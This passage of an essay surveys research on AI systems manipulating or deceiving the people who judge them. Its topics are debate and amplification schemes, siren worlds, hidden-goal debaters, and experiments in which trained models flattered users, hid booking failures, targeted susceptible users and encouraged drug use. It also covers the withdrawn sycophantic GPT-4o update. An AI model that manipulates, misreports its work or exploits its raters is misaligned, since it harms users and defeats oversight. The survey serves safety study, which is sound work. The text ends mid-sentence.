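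Buijsman and colleagues are especially worried about users outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, because language models tend to reflect those societies' values and could draw everyone else towards them. Aboodi replied that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is also peculiar to those societies. On that view, an AI that refused to influence people except in ways they had chosen would be promoting one culture's idea of a good life.

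## Using improved human judgement as the standard

Designers could settle disputes about legitimate change by asking what the people affected would say if they had better judgement. This approach, called value amplification, might guard against manipulation, because someone who sees through a sales pitch is less likely to be swayed by it. But whatever improves a person's judgement can also distort it, so amplification gives an AI a new way to influence people.

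### Plans chosen for looking good

Armstrong's thought experiment about siren worlds shows why people's present judgements are a poor target. Suppose an evil AI can only describe possible futures and how to reach them, then faithfully carry out any plan that people approve after inspecting its description. The AI can still do enormous harm, because a whole future contains far more than anyone can inspect. It can offer a future that passes every check people would make but is full of suffering wherever they wouldn't look.

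Inspecting a possible future may also change the person inspecting it. Armstrong imagines one that looks strange and slightly wrong at first but hints at something worth exploring. The longer he looks, the more he feels he is learning what a good life is, and each of his doubts gets a satisfying answer. By the time he approves, he is partly using standards he picked up from the future he was judging.

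The argument holds without the evil AI. Siren worlds exist among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a search for the future that people would rate highest could find one.

The winning future might also just be very good at impressing people, without hiding anything terrible. Armstrong calls this a marketing world. For example, a society of puppets whose controller makes them look happy would score higher than a society of free, happy people, because the puppets can smile whenever an inspector might be watching, while the happy people are busy with other things.

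Searching less thoroughly reduces the risk. Suppose one future in a thousand is good enough for people to accept, one in a billion is a siren world, and siren worlds always score highest. A trillion futures would then include about a thousand siren worlds. Picking the highest-scoring future would always select one, while picking at random from the acceptable futures would select one about once in a million tries.

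Armstrong also suggests limiting the choice to the possible results of 25 real yes-or-no decisions, none of which can be whether to switch on an AI that seeks people's approval. That leaves 2²⁵ futures, or about 34 million. At the same rate, there is only a 3% chance that they include a siren world. Both methods mean no longer trying to find the best option. Amplification would instead improve the judge, so that an AI could search harder without fooling her.

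### Four definitions of better judgement

*The Pointers Problem* lists four proposals for amplifying human judgement. One is coherent extrapolated volition, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which defines people's amplified values as what they would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew somewhat more and had grown up longer together. An AI couldn't simulate that improved society in full, so it would have to reason about what that society would conclude. The definition is abstract and doesn't include a training method, and people couldn't directly check the AI's estimate.

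Iterated amplification, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, defines amplified judgement as the answer a person would give with help from other people who have the same kind of help. This arrangement is usually called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". To judge a farming policy, for example, the person might ask one helper about soil and another about prices, and each of them could ask helpers of their own. If each person asks ten helpers and the chain goes six levels down, judging one policy takes over a million people.

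The training method approximates this with AI assistants:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the person and A[n] is the current assistant. Amplify lets H work with many copies of the assistant, and Distil trains a faster AI to reproduce what they do together. That AI becomes the assistant in the next round. The method assumes that people can break any hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. A commenter on Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls this the strong version of "factored cognition".

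Debate defines amplified judgement as the answer that would win an ideal debate between AI systems, with a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed approximating this judgement by training AI agents on a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

For example, suppose an AI claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £20,000, and the judge has time to read only one. The AI gives separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. Its opponent, which has read them all, points to the half with the wrong total, and the AI has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one receipt is left, and the judge reads it. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals must be wrong in every round, so a good opponent can always lead the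 judge to a receipt whose amount the AI misstated.

Irving and colleagues used this idea to argue that a judge limited to short calculations could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Their argument assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes about what she reads. Debate is less demanding for people than iterated amplification, because the debaters break the question down and the judge only has to check their breakdown.

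Recursive reward modelling defines human values as the utility function that people would specify with help from powerful AI agents, which people have aligned by the same process. Designers would first train agents on tasks that people can judge unaided, then use those agents to help people rate harder tasks. For example, someone rating a farming policy might use one agent to check its claims about soil and another to look for side effects. Her ratings would then train the next agent.

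### Steering a person with true summaries

In iterated amplification, the person depends on her assistants for most of what she knows about a hard problem. Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that assistants who summarize information and predict outcomes can push her to any decision they like by how they phrase things, without lying. For example, she might approve a farming policy if their summary says it raises yields by a fifth, but reject it if their summary says it destroys half the county's hedgerows, even though both summaries are true.

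If the assistants are copies of one AI, they share its biases, so their summaries all lean the same way even without a conspiracy. Armstrong suspects that a neutral summary may sometimes be impossible, because people's preferences are partly unformed and contradictory, and any way of presenting a question may change them. The person the assistants help also has to resolve the contradictions in her preferences while she works. If she happens not to think of a value at the crucial moment, it could disappear from everything the later assistants do.

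The same method could unintentionally produce manipulative assistants. Suppose she sets several assistants to work on a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces something she likes. The next assistant learns to reproduce this procedure, so it learns to produce acceptable plans quickly. Armstrong expects that a few rounds of this would produce assistants that are expert at manipulating her.

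How fast this happens depends on how well manipulation works. Suppose 1% of plans are manipulative at first, and each round copies plans in proportion to how often she accepts them. If she accepts manipulative plans four times as often as honest ones, they make up 72% of plans after four rounds. If she accepts them only 10% more often, they take 49 rounds to reach half. Checking for manipulation might slow this down, but it would also favour assistants that are good at seeming honest.

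People can cause the problem too. Armstrong imagines being the person in an early round and distrusting the people who will take his place later, when the assistants are more powerful. He might ask his assistants for the right wording to keep those people from making a mistake. He would mean well, but the next assistant would learn from his example to manipulate people.

A commenter replied that the article Armstrong had mainly relied on leaves out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's plan. In that plan, each assistant tries to help its user and keep her in control, instead of maximizing a utility function. An AI with slightly wrong values may resist correction, but one that is slightly wrong about what its user wants can still know that she would like it to improve. The commenter warned that this advantage could be illusory, and that the plan fails if the person training the assistants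 isn't trying to be corrigible herself. Armstrong doubted that corrigibility would solve the problem of inconsistent values.

The reply works better against assistants that want to manipulate than against the problem of summaries, because even a helpful assistant has to decide whether to mention the yields or the hedgerows first. Another commenter pointed out that iterated amplification splits work into small tasks that people can understand, so they could find where a decision went wrong. This would be harder after Distil has compressed those tasks into a single AI.

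Recursive reward modelling has the same weakness, since people specify their values with information from their helpers. Debate has a better defence against one-sided summaries, because an opponent can bring up the hedgerows. But this only gives the opponent a reason to object to statements that affect the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who also cares about something else. It maximizes

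U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at the hidden goal, and λ is how much the hidden goal matters. Many different arguments can win a debate, so the debater can choose whichever winning argument best serves the hidden goal.

In their formal model, one debater reports the probability of each next step in a long calculation, and an opponent can challenge any report. The judge then checks the challenged report and rejects it only if the error is above a threshold. The debater can therefore make its reports slightly too high or too low, depending on some fact the judge never asked about. Each report reveals almost nothing about that fact, but many reports together can reveal it. Similarly, ten tosses are too few to show that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, but 10,000 tosses would give about 5,100 heads, compared with about 4,900 for a coin that lands heads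 49% of the time.

Holland and colleagues show that the total information disclosed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when every report passes the accuracy test and the verdict is correct. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces this disclosure but gives the judge more work. Their result makes Armstrong's worry precise, but they measure what a debate reveals and don't test whether it changes anyone's values.

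### An AI inside its own standard

An AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition serves the conclusions of imaginary people, so it has no real judge to talk to or mislead. But it might still influence the imaginary people, as in one of the scenarios Demski used to state the very hard problem of wireheading.

In that scenario, the society realizes that it is part of a thought experiment for making decisions about the real world. To understand those decisions better, it simulates the real world, including the AI. If the simulated AI takes over the deliberation, it can make the society settle on values that are very easy to satisfy, which benefits the real AI.

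This problem can arise even if nobody runs the simulation. The real AI is only reasoning about what the society would decide, and it could predict that the copy would take control of it.

The best remedy Demski had seen for such cases is to cut the path of influence, but here there seems to be no ordinary causal path to cut. The real AI's actions don't cause anything in the imaginary society, but the copy there runs the same program and so makes the same choice. An AI that takes this into account has a reason to choose a takeover. An AI that considers only the effects of its own actions might avoid the problem, unless it can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

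The same thing could happen to an AI that does whatever HCH would tell it at each moment. If the people in HCH think about the AI in enough detail, their answer will depend on what the AI would do, and the AI might learn to exploit this. Demski suggests that designers could keep the AI out of the idealized deliberation, or let it in but make sure it can't manipulate anyone there. The first option would make it hard for people to judge the AI's plans, because they couldn't think about the AI in detail. In both cases, the judges could be manipulated even though they are wise and imaginary.

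### Objections that people can understand

Debate can protect people from a terrible plan only if someone can explain to them what is wrong with it. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong considered whether this is always possible. A hellworld is a world of very low value by human standards. Armstrong suggested that a trustworthy AI could always give at least a summary of the problem.

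He argues that a world can be terrible in this sense only if it violates people's values, and that those values have to come from people somehow. Perhaps a procedure removes contradictions from their values, or works out what they would think after more reflection. The AI could then name the value that the world violates and explain which part of the procedure led to that value. If nobody could ever give even this indirect explanation, it is hard to see why the world would count as violating human values.

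But a summary may not convince anyone, and a full explanation could change the listener's values. Armstrong thinks people can hear only a small part of what there is to say without their values changing fundamentally. One example from the discussion under his post is a ten-year lecture, which few people could sit through without any change in their values. One commenter, who could recognize bad art but couldn't explain in formal language what made it bad, suggested that some harms might be like true mathematical statements that have no proof.

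Demski was also pessimistic, because he thought that people with enough time for philosophy might find important features of a plan that lie beyond PSPACE, and so beyond what the original theory of debate covers. Another reader worried that an explanation might always exist but take so long to find that the terrible world would come about first. One could reply that if people can't see a harm even with every kind of help, they probably don't care about it very strongly. This seems reasonable for obscure preferences, but much less so for suffering that someone has deliberately hidden.

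Armstrong's argument also assumes an AI that always speaks in ways that increase people's understanding. He is very sceptical that we can get one, and says that anyone who had one would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI safe. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tries to use competition between AIs instead of trusting one to speak this way. He calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a "defeater", and assumes that every bad proposal has one. An AI trained to find defeaters could still invent clever objections to good plans, so he also assumes that every bad objection has a defeater.

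He then describes a game in which two AI systems take turns. A player gets 1 point if its objection looks decisive to a human judge, and the player it defeats loses 2. In his example, someone has found $100, and one AI advises her to buy a kitten. The other AI objects that she may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes.

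Suppose a false objection always convinces the judge at first, but the opponent will refute it unless the debate ends. If the debate ends after each turn with probability p, the false objection is worth, on average,

1 − 2 × (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An honest player could concede and get 0, so lying is a bad strategy if p is less than one half. If a defeated player lost only 1 point, the false objection would be worth 1 − (1 − p) = p, and lying would always be better than conceding.

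The calculation depends on the truth having an advantage. If a dishonest player could always find another reply that convinces the judge, true objections would be as open to rebuttal as false ones. After discussing this with a critic, Demski conceded that in that case a judge could not tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, and that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule. He still hoped that convincing lies would be harder to find in training.

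Tests with human debaters uncovered another problem. An honest debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has smaller prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no such factors below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but may not know which. The judge might notice that this argument looks suspicious, but in debates about physics, dishonest debaters built arguments with hidden errors that researchers could not easily distinguish from long, honest ones.

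The hypothesis also doesn't specify who must find the objection convincing. Natural Bob, who had never seen conspiracy videos, would have agreed with an objection to being shown them, but Influenced Bob might fully understand the same objection and not care. An objection can therefore protect someone only if they hear it before the AI changes the values that the objection appeals to.

### Experiments with debate

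In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people who start with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement in each pair. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges picked a statement before and after the debate.

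The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one of the statements, possibly the false one, and the judge can ask it questions. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and over 40 experiments with language models as judges. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
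|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate made judges more accurate, but consultancy didn't. Judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, so its final lead of 9 points may be a fairer measure of the benefit than its own gain of 16 points. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the evidence for this is very weak (p = 1.0).

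Deliberation among judges could make their judgements worse. When similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Adding judges may therefore offer little protection if they all have the same weaknesses.

Debate did better on a more familiar subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of factual claims about COVID-19, found that people were right 70.1% of the time with debate. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. The study presents this as a reason to use such models as judges, but the mixed results from Carro and colleagues suggest that the judges' reliability depends on the model and the questions.

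These experiments used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) looked at subjective questions and found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions they favoured. This helps the judge if the debater's opinion is right, but a debater that holds a mistaken view may argue for it just as well as an opponent argues for the truth. The researchers couldn't measure the judges' accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers, and many questions about values also lack agreed answers.

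Using debate to train an AI is a harder test, because the AI can learn what fools its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker AI to judge a stronger one. Debate led to less reward hacking (earning a high rating without doing the task well) than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. The judge's performance stayed stable, but accuracy stopped improving before it reached the level achieved by training on verified answers. The paper still predicts that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict what they can do. It also warns that results may differ for tasks involving value judgements.

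Debate appears to make judges harder to mislead, but it may help less as the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier tests of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

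### Treating feedback as evidence

Amplification is meant to produce judgement good enough for an AI to rely on. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski also suggests that the AI could instead treat every judgement as a proxy, a fallible sign of what people value, and none as the final standard. He compares this with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which took a similar approach to wireheading, Goodhart's law and manipulation. He points especially to its fifth section, but doesn't think the document contains enough to make the idea work.

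Demski gives the example of someone who wants to eliminate depression but can think of it only as a single condition. An AI understands depression as many linked problems and has no concept of depression as such. If the AI's goal is for her estimate of depression to match its own, it can succeed by convincing her that depression has been cured. Demski would instead have the AI use models that she has good reason to think track depression better than she can. People already trust experts this way. She might believe a brilliant psychiatrist's diagnosis over her own because of what she knows about the psychiatrist's training and research.

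This means she judges whether the AI's way of reaching answers is reliable, instead of checking each answer. An AI could still manipulate her into trusting it, so Demski also wants people to give feedback on how it thinks, which he calls process-level feedback. When the dinner assistant plans to talk its user into liking burgers, she could tell it that it has misread its goal, because "give me what I want" didn't mean "change what I want". Process-level feedback would correct the interpretation of the goal that makes manipulation look like success, whereas cutting the influence path removes the incentive to manipulate from the AI's calculations.

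Feedback on outputs alone can't do this reliably. Suppose one version of the assistant aims for what is good for the user, and another aims for a high rating from her. If she always rates dinners correctly, both versions serve the same dinners and get the same ratings, so the designers can't tell from the ratings which one they have trained. If she sometimes rates dinners wrongly, the second version gets higher ratings. And if the assistant can raise its ratings by persuading her to like burgers, training on those ratings rewards it for doing so.

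More feedback can make this worse. Suppose she rates 1,000 dinners and gets 20 wrong, always because she overrates food served on an elegant plate. The first version treats her mistakes as random errors that happen 2% of the time. The second predicts every rating exactly, including the mistakes, so her ratings favour it by a factor of about 2¹⁴¹. After 10,000 dinners at the same error rate, the factor is about 2¹⁴¹⁴. A prior that favours the first version could outweigh this evidence for a while, but enough ratings would eventually outweigh any prior of fixed strength.

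The intended version has a better chance if it also models her mistakes, as the human belief models described earlier do. It can then account for her overrating elegant plates and still aim for good food. Both versions then predict her ratings equally well, so even a modest prior in favour of the right interpretation could decide between them, and would serve much the same purpose as process-level feedback. But designers can't get this prior just by preferring simple explanations, because "she wants whatever she rates highly" is shorter than a description of her values and all her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann found this difficulty with simplicity.

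One reader doubted that the problem applies to most trained systems, since they may never come to care about reward or to reason about how they get it. Demski replied that almost any kind of feedback raises similar concerns. If a system does learn to model the people who rate it, their ratings won't discourage the modelling, because modelling them helps the system earn good ratings. He suggests testing any proposed training method by looking for its own version of wireheading.

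Process-level feedback isn't yet a usable method because people can't reliably see how an AI interprets its goal. An AI's explanation of its reasoning is just another output, so if people rate the explanation, the AI could learn to write whatever they like to read. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski imagines a tool that shows what is happening inside an AI, so that trainers could penalize any reasoning about how to convince the judge. This would suit his own game, where both players are supposed to be honest. In ordinary debate, one player usually has to defend a worse answer, so the penalty might stop that player from learning to play.

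Even with such a tool, people would have to recognize manipulation, and they disagree about what counts. Designers would also need a rule for weighing one kind of feedback against another. Suppose the user rates burgers highly after the sales talk but tells the assistant to stop persuading her. If all feedback is fallible, the assistant could treat her ratings as the mistake, or it could treat her instruction as the mistake and keep persuading her. Demski's proposal requires the assistant to choose correctly but doesn't specify how.

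## What experiments show about models and people

An assistant that learns from its user's ratings will try to influence her only if doing so raises the ratings, and it will succeed only if she gives in. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately. Some train language models on feedback and watch how the models treat the people who give it. Others measure how much a conversation with a language model influences real people.

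### Training a model on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn good ratings from users. Companies like this kind of feedback because it is free and reflects what customers enjoy. Another language model simulated the users, reading each conversation and rating the replies as a particular person might. The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected problems.

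| Conversation | Simulated user | What the user rates highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for doing it | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing of no error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The conversation, after trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
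| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round of the new training, it held conversations that began from a stock of about 128,000 opening situations. The simulated user gave a probability to every rating r from 1 to 10, and the score of a reply was the average

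Score = Σ r × P(r)

The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, which gives ten of each out of 160 conversations. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method, then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model started the next round.

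The model found higher-scoring replies through random variation in what it wrote, without being told to manipulate anyone. Before training, it almost always behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of selling medicine from work, and the trained model calls her plan clever and explains how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model, also became harmful.

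### A small minority of susceptible users

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning a model could get good ratings from them by acting harmfully. The model saw background notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

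Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them to harm themselves, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. The researchers also gave a trained model two sets of notes about the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would get him through the week at work. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but helped him plan a week without the drug when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

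The model learned to single out gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another version, gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned to harm the users who liked red. In a third version, both groups had identical opening situations, so the model could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

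A hypothetical example shows how a small minority of gameable users can be enough to reward harmful replies. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 with an ordinary user and 3 with a gameable one, while a harmful reply scores 2 and 9. A model that must treat all users alike gains from the harmful reply only if more than half of them are gameable. A model that can tell them apart gains 6 points by giving the harmful reply to each gameable user, however rare they are. If the model has only a hint, it gains from acting on the hint when the hint makes the user more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the hint must be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. Clear notes about a user can provide a hint that strong, but a real system's knowledge of its users may be much vaguer.

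Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on the average rater.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training examples into every round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's results on safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

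The researchers then had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the data before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, using a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a method that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this tactic, even though it had access to the booking tool's errors and was instructed that hiding errors was deceptive. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned to be harmful from the borderline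 ones that remained.

Training hardly changed the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the model scored the same after training as before. One would expect this if the tests included nobody like the users it had learned to exploit.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Whether or not it does, the result is discouraging for process-level feedback, because a rater who approved of any reasoning that appealed to the user's welfare would have approved of this.

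These are early results with simulated people, and only the advice conversations closely resemble the formal cases. In those conversations, the model influences what the user does, and the user rates the model after acting. In therapy, the user already wants the drug and the model is rewarded for agreeing, so nobody's values have to change. In booking, the model exploits what the user can't see, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic in that harmful choices reliably lead to good experiences in the short run. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful, so the experiments don't test the theory that an AI has more reason to change people when it plans further ahead.

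Some evidence of milder manipulation comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

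OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

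Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good.

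The episode confirms part of the simulated result outside the laboratory, since users' approval and standard tests both favored the sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report a comparison that isolated the ratings. OpenAI also did not report whether the model treated susceptible users differently. It had seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Such memory could give a model the sort of information that the simulated users' notes provided.

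### Changing people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, making it the largest study of people discussed here. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

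| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, enough to take someone from 40 to 53. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics with their colleagues, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. (The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its overall average.)

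Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

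Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the same positions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An effect of 1.9 points is still notable after a single chat. We can infer little from it about someone who talks to an AI every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work.

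In another experiment, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people either read fixed statements from a language model that expressed a strong opinion on a controversial topic or debated the topic with it. Their self-reported opinions barely changed. In the debates, both the person and the model shifted more when the model had information about the person. The two studies' results may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade by providing information, a strategy that some of them had found most effective in a large 2025 study of political persuasion. People may also hold firmer opinions on topics that are already controversial.

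### Getting people to act

Changing an opinion doesn't always change what someone does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations to the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, 2,888 participants (including a control group) could give any part of a £1 bonus.

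The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave, gave more. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

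The larger donations don't show that the AI made anyone care more about children. The researchers had instructed it to explain what donations achieve, so someone who already cared could have given more because she now expected her money to do more good. The stakes were also low, since few people would have to reconsider their values to give away 21 pence they had just received.

### Measuring values more directly

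Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. For four acts, each participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and for four others, with a chatbot that talked about something else. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

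| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two columns were not statistically significant.

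The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time anyway. This drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The control ratings were already near the middle on average, so they would not show the drift clearly. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out drift as the explanation.

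Despite the title, they measured judgements about particular acts. Participants might rate the manager more leniently because they now care less about fairness, or because the chatbot convinced them that relatives can be easier to supervise. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish people, and it is hard to tell from this whether the values behind their ratings had changed.

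In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American participants to write advice for someone with a dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. Participants then answered an established questionnaire about values, which describes people who care about different things, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each description resembled them. They did this three times with different dilemmas. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text by an AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help participants think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

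To see what participants cared about more than other things, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from all of her scores. They then combined four groups of values into one number:

Personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each group's weight is the number of questions about it. A positive result means someone values her own interests more than her relations with other people.

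This number rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who had talked with a chatbot than among those who had read the text, mostly because self-enhancement rose. All three chatbots pushed people in much the same direction without being asked to. By the next dilemma, which participants faced without an AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a temporary change in which values people had in mind, not a change in their underlying order of values, which usually takes years. The distinction is reasonable, but reported values can sometimes shift for longer. In one experiment they cite, which didn't involve AI, a 30-minute exercise still had an effect four weeks later. Even a shift that lasts only a few minutes could do harm, because a person might accept a job during that time.

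### When a model learns from people it has influenced

Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and earlier models have influenced some of those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench people's existing beliefs and reduce the variety of views. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns from what the users report.

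Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If the AI becomes more confident by one unit, each user becomes more confident by λ₂. Each of them then reports this back, and the AI gives each report a weight of λ₁. After one round trip, the original unit has returned as
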